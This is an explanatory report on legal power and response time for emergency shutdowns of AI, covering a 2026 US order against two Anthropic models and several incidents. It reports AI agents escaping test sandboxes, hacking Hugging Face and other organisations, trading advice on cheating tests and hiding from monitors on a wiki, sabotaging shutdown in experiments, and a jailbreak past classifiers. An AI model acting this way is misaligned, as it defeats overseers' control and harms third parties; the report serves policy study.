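# Emergency shutdown of advanced AI: who should be able to order it, and could they act in time?

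## What would an emergency shutdown authority do, and what would count as fast enough?

An emergency shutdown authority is the legal power to order one or more AI systems to stop running immediately. Legislatures have long granted comparable powers over trains, chemical plants and aircraft, but such powers barely exist for AI. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) examined forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam and found binding stopping requirements in only seven. None of the forty fully explains how to coordinate a stop, what must be preserved, and when the system may run again.

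Pressure to fill the gap grew during 2026. In June a US export-control order led the developer Anthropic to withdraw two models from all users. In July two members of Congress introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which would let a cabinet secretary order a shutdown. In September the British government rejected calls for a kill switch, according to Hale's *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* (2026). Neither the federal proposals nor California's had become law by late November, according to *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, a Bureau of AI briefing for corporate risk officers.

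### How a frontier model runs

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of task, such as writing text, producing images or programming. Training produces a very large set of numbers called the model weights. Anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run the model.

Frontier models usually run on specialised chips in data centres. Running a model takes far less computing power than training it. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a white paper from Brown University (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), concludes from this that the places that could run a dangerous system are smaller, more numerous and harder to detect than those that could train it.

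Most people use a frontier model over the internet while its weights stay on the provider's servers. The provider of such a hosted model can cut off one user or all of them. Once the developer of an open-weight model has published the weights and other people have downloaded them, it can no longer switch off every copy. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the resulting spread of risk as international and irreversible. Colgan and colleagues imagine an intermediate case, in which a mid-sized firm licenses a closed model, adapts it and runs it on rented machines. The original developer can restrict by contract what the firm builds, but has no control over the running system.

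An agent is an AI system that can carry out a long task with little human involvement, using tools such as a web browser, a payment account or a company's files. The model inside it only produces output. Perez explains that when someone asks an agent to send an email, the model emits a request, and a separate program that holds the account's password sends the email. Whoever controls that program, which is ordinary software, can revoke the password or cut the connection, and the agent then cannot send the email, whatever the model produces next.

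### Loss of control

Most AI failures need no emergency power, because somebody responsible can fix them. Loss of control is the harder case. A study from the research organisation RAND, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), defines it as "situations where human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI", with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. The definition excludes human misuse and ordinary breakdowns.

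Other definitions are not met until later. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) uses the International AI Safety Report's definition, which requires that a system be outside anyone's control and that regaining control be either extremely costly or impossible. Under RAND's definition, an incident begins when oversight fails, and a stop may still be easy then. An official who waited for the stricter definition to apply would be acting when a stop was already extremely costly or impossible.

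Gruetzemacher also separates accidental from adversarial loss of control. In an accidental case, for instance, many agents interact faster than people can supervise them, and someone can end the trouble by breaking the links between them. In an adversarial case, the system works against the people trying to stop it. Perez cites laboratory experiments in which models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a task, some of them in up to 97% of runs. The experiments show that such sabotage is possible, but they used contrived dilemmas and so provide little evidence of how often an authority would encounter it. In a benchmark of realistic, benign scenarios, resistance to shutdown was among the rarer forms of misbehaviour, at roughly 16%.

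### What the phrase "kill switch" runs together

Mark Nitzberg of the University of California, Berkeley, told Hall in *What even is an AI kill switch?* that "in a factory, it's one big switch, and it shuts off all the machines". The manager who may order the shutdown, the switch and the person who operates it are all in the same building. With AI, they usually belong to different organisations, so it helps to name them separately. The emergency shutdown authority is the legal power to order a shutdown. The kill switch is the technical means of carrying it out. The switch operator is whoever can physically or technically carry out the order, such as a developer, a cloud provider, a data centre or an electricity utility.

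The House bill gives the power to order a shutdown to the Secretary of Homeland Security, who must consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence and determine that a serious incident has occurred. Companies must maintain the technical ability to stop a model from running, cut off its users and shut it down. The company carries out the order and must confirm that it has done so, and the Secretary must then check this by audit, inspection or other forensic review. The bill covers only companies that offer a model to others and earn at least $500 million a year from it. It does not cover utilities, or firms that privately run a copy they have downloaded.

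An authority with the legal power to order a shutdown may therefore be unable to carry one out. Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji (2026) point out in *AI Kill Switches* that the organisation with technical control over a given means of stopping may not be the technology's developer or owner. Perez goes further and argues that the developer, deployer and infrastructure operator can each stop part of an agentic system, but none can stop all of it. He has some evidence that legal power and technical means do not always go together in practice. He had two language models from different laboratories code about 1,400 recorded AI incidents. In about 80% of the 1,213 he retained, nobody stopped the system. Where a stop was possible but did not happen, the missing element was mostly legal or institutional for harms such as fraud and deepfakes, and mostly technical capacity for physical harms and agentic systems.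 If that pattern holds, a statute that created only a legal power would help least with the systems that most concern its supporters.

People can have both the authority and the means to shut something down and still not decide to do it. In February 2026, a man fell at the bottom of an escalator at a station near Boston, and his clothing caught in the steps. A marked stop button was within reach, and any passer-by was allowed to press it. Riders went past for more than twenty minutes before a transit employee stopped the escalator, and the man died ten days later.

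The legal power to order an emergency shutdown of AI could go to a head of government or minister, an independent agency, the AI companies, or an international body.

### One model, one developer, one country, the world

The narrowest order would stop one model by shutting down every running copy that the switch operator controls. A wider order would stop everything one developer runs. This might make sense if an intruder, human or AI, had got into the developer's systems and nobody could tell which models were affected.

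A shutdown order for one country is ambiguous. It could cover systems running on the country's soil, systems its companies own, or systems its residents use. A model may belong to an American company, run in an Irish data centre and serve customers in Kenya, so which machines had to be switched off would depend on the interpretation.

A worldwide order could cover one system wherever it runs, or all frontier models everywhere. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at RAND, told Hall that a local cutoff is "probably technically trivial", since someone can unplug a cable, but that a global one would be "an almost impossible thing to do". He also thought local measures were enough for the incidents seen so far. A wider order requires more operators to shut systems down, and one that crosses borders also requires other governments to agree.

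At any of these scopes, the authority can also order graduated measures short of a full stop, such as slowing a model, cutting off some users or disabling one capability.

### Response time

Response time runs from the start of an incident to a confirmed stop. It has six parts:

response time = detection + attribution + decision + transmission + execution + verification

An authority is fast enough if this sum is shorter than the time until the harm becomes irreversible or the system spreads beyond reach, whichever comes first.

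In an invented case, a logistics company's AI agent begins renting servers with stolen passwords. On day 12 it places working copies of itself on machines in several countries, and nobody can find them all. The table shows how the response unfolds.

| Part | What has to happen | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Someone notices the activity and raises the alarm | 21 days |
| Attribution | Investigators establish which system is responsible and where it runs | 2 days |
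| Decision | The authority checks the alarm, weighs the options and gives the order | 10 minutes |
| Transmission | The order reaches the right switch operators, who confirm that it is genuine | 20 minutes |
| Execution | The switch operators stop the system | 1 hour 30 minutes |
| Verification | Someone confirms that no copy is still running | 6 hours |

The total is 23 days and 8 hours. A minister who decided in ten minutes, or even instantly, would still be too late, because the copies escaped nine days before anyone raised the alarm.

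Now suppose better monitoring detects the activity in two hours, attribution takes one hour, and the agent needs twelve hours to spread. The five parts other than the decision take 10 hours and 50 minutes, which leaves 1 hour and 10 minutes to decide. The minister who decides in ten minutes would act in time, but a cabinet that needs a day would not. In general, the time available for a decision is the deadline minus the time the other five parts take. If the result is negative, the shutdown will come too late whoever orders it.

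An incident in July 2026 shows how much the early parts can matter. About 1,200 OpenAI agents, which the company was testing for their cyber capabilities, found a way to communicate and broke out to the open internet, and 700 of them compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. So the six parts need not always run one after another, but an authority that wants to stop the agents themselves has to know whose they are.

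*The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (Scribner, 2026) reports that OpenAI has since changed its procedures, and its responders must now pause suspicious activity unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. OpenAI also estimates in hindsight that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. If that estimate is right, the time gained by earlier detection is about fifty times the half hour allowed for the decision.

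Detection may also be slow because there is no obvious moment to detect. *Q&A* (2026), a newsletter from the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), says people might lose control of a frontier model "gradually, and then suddenly", a phrase borrowed from Hemingway, and probably not overnight with obvious warnings. The decision may be slow for a similar reason, since Somani and colleagues found no clear thresholds in the industry's safety frameworks for when an incident should trigger an emergency response. An adversarial system could delay several stages of the response at once. Colgan and colleagues describe how it might feed its operators false monitoring data, deceive the people who would order a shutdown, or compromise the computers that would carry the order.

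The total response time should include verification, even though a successful shutdown takes effect when the order is carried out. Until someone checks that the shutdown worked, the authority cannot know whether it needs to issue a second, broader order.

A shutdown has to come before the system spreads too widely to stop and before it does irreversible harm. The first deadline depends on where the system runs. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) describes shutdown as relatively straightforward while a system is confined to data centres and much more difficult once it has spread widely across personal computers. Colgan and colleagues add that a shutdown is unlikely to work if an agent can re-establish itself elsewhere faster than people can detect it and issue an order. Irreversible harm can happen while the system is still in one place. Perez gives the example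 of an agent that sells off an investor's holdings faster than the investor can read the confirmations. Stopping the agent afterwards is easy but does not recover the holdings. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly distinguishes stopping a component from stopping the process it belongs to, since other people and systems may already have acted on the component's output.

Speed alone would be a poor standard, because an authority could decide almost instantly by ordering a stop at every alarm, and would then shut down hospitals' and banks' systems needlessly. Ordering a shutdown when there is no emergency is a false alarm, and failing to order one during an emergency is a missed alarm. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar dilemma for AI policy in general, where acting too early can entrench ineffective measures and waiting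 for conclusive data can leave society exposed.

### Four tests of legitimacy

A fast order can still be one that nobody had the right to give. An emergency shutdown is legitimate to the extent that it passes four tests:

- **Lawful authorisation.** A law in force before the emergency gives this holder this power, and the order stays within its limits.
- **Accountability afterwards.** The holder has to explain the decision and can suffer consequences for a bad one.
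- **Review by someone else.** A court or another body independent of the holder can overturn the order.
- **Acceptance by those affected.** The people who bear the consequences, including people abroad, recognise the holder's right to decide even when they dislike the decision.

Accountability and review can come after a shutdown order, so they need not delay it. The House bill works this way. The Secretary must report to Congress on the order. The company has 48 hours to ask for reconsideration, but the order stays in force meanwhile, and the request fails if the Secretary does not answer within five days. The company also has 60 days to petition a federal appeals court for review.

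Acceptance is the weak point of any national power over a model used worldwide. Under the bill, only the company has the right to challenge an order. Users are entitled only to notice, "to the extent practicable". A hospital in another country that had come to depend on the model would have no standing under the bill to object, and neither would its government.

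## What happened when the US government had two AI models switched off in June 2026?

On Friday 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreigners from using its two newest models, and by about ten that night the company had withdrawn them from everyone. The government had never before used export controls to halt access to a commercial AI model in wide public use, as Nolan reported in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026).

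Anthropic had released the models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, three days earlier. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they share one underlying model, which finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic released it only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive work. Fable 5 went to the general public with much stronger safeguards, including classifiers, smaller AI systems that watch a conversation and block requests that look like hacking. A technique for getting past such safeguards is called a jailbreak.

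### From a phone call to a shutdown

Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors and its main supplier of cloud computing. Within two days of the release, Amazon's researchers had found prompts that made Fable 5 give information about cyberattacks that the safeguards should have blocked. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic, and that the government learned of the finding almost by accident. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did the same day. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

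An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. But a source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m. Eastern time, cited a "national security threat" without giving details, and allowed the company 90 minutes to take both models down. The models were still running when the deadline passed at 2:30 p.m.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick also phoned Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to tell him that a letter imposing export controls was coming. Lutnick was acting at President Trump's direction, according to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026). The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It warned of criminal and civil penalties for disobeying.

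At 8:50 p.m. Anthropic posted a notice that it had suspended access, a copy of which appears in IsDown's *We've suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026). But the programmer Simon Willison found that Fable 5 still worked at 9:01 p.m., and he ran a script that greeted it about once a minute. His published log (Willison, 2026) shows the model answering just before 9:58 p.m. and an error message a minute later. He lost access 4 hours and 38 minutes after the letter arrived.

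Cloud companies also offered the models to their own customers and controlled those customers' access. Late that evening, Amazon's cloud unit said Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for "all users in all regions", LBC reported.

### Why an order about foreigners stopped everyone

Lutnick's letter required Anthropic to obtain a licence before letting any foreign person use either model, but did not explicitly order a shutdown. US export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country, a rule known as "deemed export". The licence requirement therefore covered a customer in Paris, a French student in Boston and a French engineer at Anthropic's offices.

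Anthropic had no reliable way to tell which of its users were foreign. The R Street Institute, a think tank critical of the order, points out that people sign up for such a service with little more than an email address, are not asked their nationality, and can easily disguise their location. Because the order took effect immediately, Anthropic had no time to build a nationality check, so it cut off every user.

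The government apparently wanted the models taken offline. A US official told Axios that Amodei read the letter, realised the models would have to go offline, and called Lutnick back, and that Lutnick replied that this was the goal. If the official is right, the administration used a law about foreigners to get the shutdown it wanted. Americans and users in allied countries also lost access, and some allied politicians took the episode as a warning about depending on American AI.

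Rozenshtein (2026) notes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that restricting foreign employees, as the wording did, could also shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. Two weeks later, Commerce exempted Anthropic's foreign staff from the Mythos 5 restriction.

### A fast legal tool with an uncertain reach

Commerce used an "is informed" letter. A US agency normally publishes a proposal and invites comments before it changes a rule. The letter lets Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security skip that process and tell one company that it needs a licence, effective immediately. The company gets no hearing first, so the order can go out as soon as an official decides to send it. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, says the bureau had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

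Exported chips physically leave the country, but it is much less clear what a foreign user of a hosted model receives that counts as an export. Rozenshtein considers three possibilities.

The model weights fit the law best, because they are an item of technology that someone could carry abroad. But users of a hosted model never receive the weights, so a control on them would affect Anthropic's foreign employees but not ordinary customers.

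The government could instead control the model's dangerous outputs. The export regulations define "technology" to include information necessary for developing or using controlled items, which arguably covers instructions for a cyberattack. That would justify blocking those answers, but not all answers unless Anthropic's safeguards were too weak to separate the dangerous ones from the rest. The two sides disagreed about whether the safeguards were that weak.

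The broadest possibility, and the one the order adopted, is that any use of the model from abroad is itself an export. It is also the hardest position to defend. The law firm Mayer Brown, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), cites three advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, still on the bureau's website, in which the bureau took the opposite view of cloud software. In January the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if Commerce already had the power.

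The letter cited two legal grounds. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation against exports at risk of reaching the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the concern about foreign military intelligence has some factual basis, given what the models can reportedly do, but finds no precedent for using these grounds against every foreign person.

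Rozenshtein, writing before the grounds were public, called the legal framework "at least facially plausible". Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground". He also asked whether it was compatible with the constitutional protection of speech, which courts have extended to published computer code. The doubts about remote access look serious, but no court resolved them.

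A court nearly had the chance to rule on the order. On 23 June Legion LegalTech, an American company that had built its product on Fable 5 and had employees in Canada, sued the government in Washington. It asked the judge to cancel the order, claiming "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm to its business (The Next Web, *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown*, 2026). Legion argued that no statute gave Commerce this power. It also relied on the major questions doctrine, under which the executive needs clear authorisation from Congress for decisions of great economic and political importance (Rasser, *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, 2026). That doctrine was central to the Supreme Court's decision in February to strike down the administration's emergency tariffs.

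Legion dropped the case once access returned, according to its law firm, Spencer Fane, in *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, so the right to sue led to no court review of the order. A government that lifts an emergency order within a few weeks may never have to defend it before a judge, and the next company to receive such a letter will know no more about whether it is legal than Anthropic did.

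### Two accounts of one jailbreak

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, gave the government's version on X the next day. He said a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a way past the guardrails that separate Fable 5 from the unrestricted hacking abilities of Mythos 5. Tom's Hardware reported Sacks as saying that the administration issued the order "reluctantly" after Amodei refused its request to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Sacks described the result of the jailbreak as the "operability of a cyber weapon" and accused Anthropic of putting a consumer product ahead of safety.

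In a statement on the evening of the order, Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow. It said the technique essentially consisted of asking the model to read a body of code and fix any flaws. According to Anthropic, this had turned up a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known and that other public models could find without any jailbreak. Anthropic also complained that the government had given only verbal evidence and had not explained the security concern in its letter.

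The accounts agree that officials demanded action before sending the letter and that Anthropic left the models running. They differ on how serious the finding was, and most of the public evidence on that favours Anthropic. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, read Amazon's report and told Axios that the researchers had asked questions "normal defenders would ask AI". Anthropic later tested eight other models, some of them much less capable, and all eight could reproduce the only working attack demonstration in Amazon's report.

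This evidence is limited because Anthropic ran the tests itself and gave Moussouris the report, and the government may know more than it has published. The news site Semafor reported that officials suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak, but Nolan notes that the basis for this suspicion was unclear, and Anthropic said the White House had never raised the matter.

Officials also had a reason to treat the same jailbreak differently in different models. One told Axios that other models did not reach Mythos's level of capability, so jailbreaking them would expose less. That argument makes sense for a jailbreak that unlocks a model's strongest abilities. Anthropic says that Amazon's jailbreak did not, and nobody in the government has publicly shown otherwise, so on the available evidence the order looks like a false alarm.

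Some observers suspected a different motive. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models without limits on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and the Pentagon had labelled the company a "supply chain risk". The Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, publicly celebrated the June order. Sacks denied any connection between the dispute and the order. Outsiders cannot tell whether he is right, partly because the government published neither its evidence nor the standard it applied.

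Anthropic did not object to the government having such a power. Days before the letter arrived, Amodei had argued that the government should be able to block models that outside testing found unacceptably risky, with safeguards against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

### How the restrictions ended

Senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington by Sunday 14 June, but the talks had ended without agreement by Tuesday. Herrera and Nolan cite press reports that officials wanted guardrails nobody could bypass, which many security experts consider impossible for any current model.

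Anthropic's eventual solution was to train a new classifier, which it says blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. The classifier also makes Fable 5 refuse more harmless requests during ordinary programming. A US official quoted by Axios said that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing body, and the National Security Agency rejected Anthropic's first changes as inadequate, and that the heads of various agencies gradually approved later ones. Anthropic, however, says CAISI tested the safeguards from before and after the changes and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

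Access came back in stages. On 26 June Lutnick let a small, vetted group of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards than Fable 5, which stayed off. On 30 June, 18 days after the order, he wrote that a licence was "no longer required" for either model, as quoted in Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 returned to the public on 1 July.

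Anthropic announced at the same time that it would give the government earlier access to powerful new models and their safeguards, report significant jailbreaks quickly, and set aside staff and computing power for joint research. It presented these as its own commitments, some of which extended existing work, and not as terms of a licence. The government still kept some control after the legal restriction ended. Mythos 5 came back only for American organisations that the government had approved, according to ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026).

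Anthropic also began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a scale for the severity of jailbreaks. It would score how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. Amazon's finding would have scored close to zero on the first measure, by Anthropic's account of it. The two sides had no agreed scale in June, so officials had to judge the severity and decide how to respond within the same day.

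### The June order measured by response time

The table applies the six parts of response time to the case, counting from the release of Fable 5.

| Part | What happened | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Amazon found the jailbreak and Jassy told Bessent | About 2 days |
| Attribution | Amazon's report already named the model | None |
| Decision | Officials ran tests, argued with Anthropic and sent the letter | About 1 day |
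| Transmission | The letter went to one company, which was expecting it | Probably minutes |
| Execution | Anthropic cut off users, measured by Willison's log | 4 hours 38 minutes |
| Verification | Users could see that the models had stopped answering | Unknown |

Deciding on the shutdown took several times as long as carrying it out, though the decision was quick by government standards. The government may have had a head start. Herrera and Nolan cite a *Washington Post* report that the NSA was already pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. A government that had never considered the question might have needed more than a day.

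The government spent part of that day trying to get Anthropic to shut the models down voluntarily. If the company had agreed at 1 p.m. and taken as long to do it as it did that evening, the models would have gone offline at about 5:40 p.m., more than four hours earlier than they did. Those hours also gave Anthropic its only chance to argue that the alarm was false, and the argument failed even though it seems to have been a good one.

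The shutdown took more than four and a half hours, which is slow for a hosted service whose operator was willing to comply. Anthropic has not explained the delay, though Amodei was still talking to Lutnick after the letter arrived. The early status notice is a small example of why verification matters. For more than an hour, anyone who relied on it would have believed the models were off while at least one customer was still using them.

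The models went offline about a day after the first alarm and came back 18 days later. Most of the disruption to users came during those 18 days, when the models were already offline and the urgency had passed. Rasser, who wants Congress to create a review agency for such cases, proposes that restrictions lapse if the government misses its deadlines for validating the threat.

### Why loss of control would be harder

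Almost everything about the June case made a shutdown easier. Anthropic obeyed the order, although it thought the order was wrong. If it had refused, the government could have sought penalties, but a prosecution takes months. To stop the models that night, officials would have had to go to the cloud providers and data centres, and the letter was not addressed to them.

The models were also hosted rather than open-weight, so Anthropic and a few cloud companies could cut off every customer. Neither model did anything to prevent its withdrawal. Attribution took no time and verification was simple, because nobody had to wonder whether the monitoring data were false or a copy was running undetected on another machine.

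Even under these conditions, the response would have been too slow for some emergencies. An agent that needed twelve hours to copy itself out of reach would have escaped before Lutnick sent his letter.

The most important difference is the danger itself. Officials feared that people would misuse Fable 5, and people cannot misuse a hosted model once they lose access to it. In a loss of control, the system may be acting without any user. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were running in the company's own tests, so an order to cut off foreign customers would not have stopped them.

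## How quickly do AI incidents unfold?

In most of the 2026 AI incidents with published timelines, the harm took place over hours or days, often after weeks of warning signs that nobody acted on. The July intrusion into Hugging Face has the fullest record because both companies involved published reconstructions.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

The agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking a routine test. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI had removed the safeguards used in its public products. Most of the agents ran on an internal research model that the company never intended to release. Each agent was supposed to work alone, without internet access, but they communicated by leaving messages in a shared OpenAI system. They targeted Hugging Face because they expected to find the test's answers there.

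The table combines OpenAI's technical report with Hugging Face's timeline, which noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* sets out day by day.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent posts the first message to other agents |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet; around this time an OpenAI team notices |
| 27 June | An alert leads OpenAI's responders to the test; on-call staff advise that it need not stop |
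| 5 July | After an outage, OpenAI takes the compromised system offline |
| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resume |
| 8 July, 00:06 | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11 July, 04:38 | Agents obtain the first confidential data from Hugging Face |
| 11 July, 22:43 | Agents gain administrator control of several groups of Hugging Face's servers |
| 13 July, 00:50 | Agents copy private source code |
| 13 July, 14:14 | Last recorded action, after Hugging Face cuts network access |
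| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 19 July, 12:03 | OpenAI's monitoring raises an alert |
| 19 July, 17:37 | OpenAI begins stopping the test runs |
| 20 July | The companies realise that they are investigating the same incident |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |
| 29 July | OpenAI shuts down one more version of the model |

The intrusion into Hugging Face lasted 57 hours and 36 minutes, from the first confidential data to the last recorded action. People familiar with the investigation told Bloomberg that a human hacker would have needed weeks to do what the AI agents did in hours (Axios, *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot*, 2026). The agents worked faster by sharing what they found. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that after one agent found a way to extract data from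 Hugging Face, hundreds of others were using it within hours.

Hugging Face was the first to notice the attack. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company's monitoring software, which uses language models to separate real threats from routine noise, connected several warnings that looked minor on their own. The warnings did not get the priority they deserved during the attack, and 11 July was a Saturday. The security team cut the agents off on Monday 13 July. The company has since changed its system so that a serious alert reaches a responder within minutes on any day.

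That protected Hugging Face but did not stop the agents, which were running on OpenAI's machines. They spent the next six days breaking further into OpenAI's research network. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether its data was safe. Two days later, OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert about unusual account activity, and staff began stopping the test runs 5 hours and 34 minutes later. In the meantime, agents read 956 stored passwords, keys and other secrets, and took full control of one of the underlying machines.

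OpenAI did not learn that its agents had attacked another company until 20 July, when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and found that Hugging Face had already cancelled them because of the attack (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). By 23 July, OpenAI believed it had shut down everything using that family of models, but it then found another version and shut it down on 29 July. Although OpenAI owned the machines, it took ten days from the alert to account for every copy.

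The dates of the intrusion are fairly certain, because Hugging Face's logs match OpenAI's records. The account of what OpenAI noticed, and when, relies mostly on the company's own statements. Greenblatt and the other outside investigators worked almost entirely with records from 7 to 13 July, which don't cover the early warnings or the response.

### When governments and the public learned of it

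Hugging Face reported the intrusion to the FBI before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible and before the two companies had shared what they knew, according to a source in Reuters' *OpenAI failed to detect rogue AI agent for days, sources say* (2026). Hugging Face could describe the attack but could not name the system behind it, so a shutdown authority that received the same call would not have known whom to order.

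It is less clear when OpenAI informed the government. A White House official said on 23 July that President Trump's technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, had received a briefing, according to Reuters' *Trump tech adviser was briefed on OpenAI agent going rogue* (2026). When members of Congress asked OpenAI whether it had shared information with law enforcement or any other agency, OpenAI did not name any in its reply, according to a letter from Representative Greg Casar (2026). The AI Kill Switch Act followed the public disclosure within two weeks.

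Existing reporting rules would not have revealed the incident much sooner. California requires developers of frontier models to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, but the San Francisco news site Mission Local reported that a state official told a hearing this incident "did not meet the threshold". LawAI considers it "far from clear" whether the state laws on incident reporting applied. The European Union also allows 15 days for serious incidents, and two days for the most severe. Fifteen days from the start of the breach would have been 26 July, almost two weeks after Hugging Face had ended it. A two-day limit is closer to what an emergency requires, but it doesn't help if the company hasn't noticed the incident.

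### Other incidents took months to surface

OpenAI's agents had also been using a largely dormant German programming wiki as a message board for about two months. They made more than 15,000 edits, many of them to exchange advice on cheating in tests and hiding from human monitors. When the wiki's moderators began deleting the pages in June, one agent directed the others to a backup. The activity stopped abruptly after visitors with OpenAI addresses looked at the site. The researchers who uncovered the activity took this as a sign that OpenAI staff had stepped in. The public learned of it only in September (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*).

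Anthropic found three incidents of its own, the earliest from April, after OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to check 141,006 past test runs. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), a misconfiguration had given Claude models internet access during security exercises, and they broke into the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic began the review on 23 July, stopped all its cybersecurity tests that day and had identified all three incidents by the next. The evidence had been in its records for up to three months. Anthropic told the organisations on 27 July and the public on 30 July. The two organisations it managed to reach had not noticed the break-ins.

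Google's models broke into three companies in May during tests by the same outside contractor, Irregular. Google knew by July but did not disclose the break-ins until the *Wall Street Journal* asked in September (Willison, 2026). Google said it had seen no need to disclose them because the model had done no harm and had stopped each time it identified the company as real. In August, Meta confirmed a similar break-in and promised a full account, but gave no timings at that point (Fortune, 2026).

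### How much time would people have?

Incidents fall into three groups by how much time people have to respond: seconds to minutes, hours to days, and weeks of unnoticed activity. An incident can belong to more than one group, as the July incident does.

The evidence for this sorting is thin. Only a handful of AI incidents have usable timelines. Nearly all of them arose in training or testing, often with safeguards removed, and the companies involved wrote most of the accounts. None describes a model copying its own weights beyond its developer's reach, the event an emergency shutdown would most need to prevent. Incidents that nobody noticed are missing from the record. Nobody has measured the speed of the fastest kind of AI incident, so the best figures come from ordinary software.

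### Seconds to minutes

The Slammer worm, a tiny program that copied itself between computers running Microsoft database software, appeared on 25 January 2003. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports that the number of infected computers at first doubled about every 8.5 seconds. Within ten minutes the worm had reached more than 90% of vulnerable computers, and it infected at least 75,000 in all. It contained no instructions to damage them, but its traffic overloaded networks, which put cash machines out of service and led airlines to cancel flights.

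If a minister had taken ten minutes to decide, the worm would have almost finished spreading by the time the order was given, even if every other step had been instant. At its initial rate, the worm multiplied the number of infected machines by more than a hundred every minute. Network operators later blocked its traffic, which relieved the congestion but came too late to prevent the infections. Microsoft had published a fix six months earlier, and computers that had installed it were safe.

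The CrowdStrike failure of 19 July 2024 was slower and involved no attacker. The security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update at 04:09 UTC that made Windows computers crash. It withdrew the update 78 minutes later, at 05:27. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million machines had crashed by then. Many kept crashing before they could receive the correction, so technicians had to repair them by hand. On 25 July, six days after the faulty update, CrowdStrike said that about 97% of the Windows machines running its software were back online.

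In those 78 minutes, the company detected the problem, recognised its own update as the cause and withdrew it, without needing anyone's permission. To make any difference, an outside authority would have had to learn of the problem, understand it and send an order within the same period. It could hardly have acted faster than the company, and repairs would still have taken days.

In the closest AI case, one of Anthropic's three, a Claude model uploaded a malicious software package to a public registry. The package stayed there for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. The registry's automatic security checks removed it, and nobody at Anthropic knew about the incident at the time.

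In incidents this fast, each part of the response that waits for a person is too slow on its own. A human authority can therefore affect the outcome only through what it arranged beforehand, such as an automatic trigger. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives fully autonomous shutdown of its own systems in severe cases as the eventual goal.

### Hours to days

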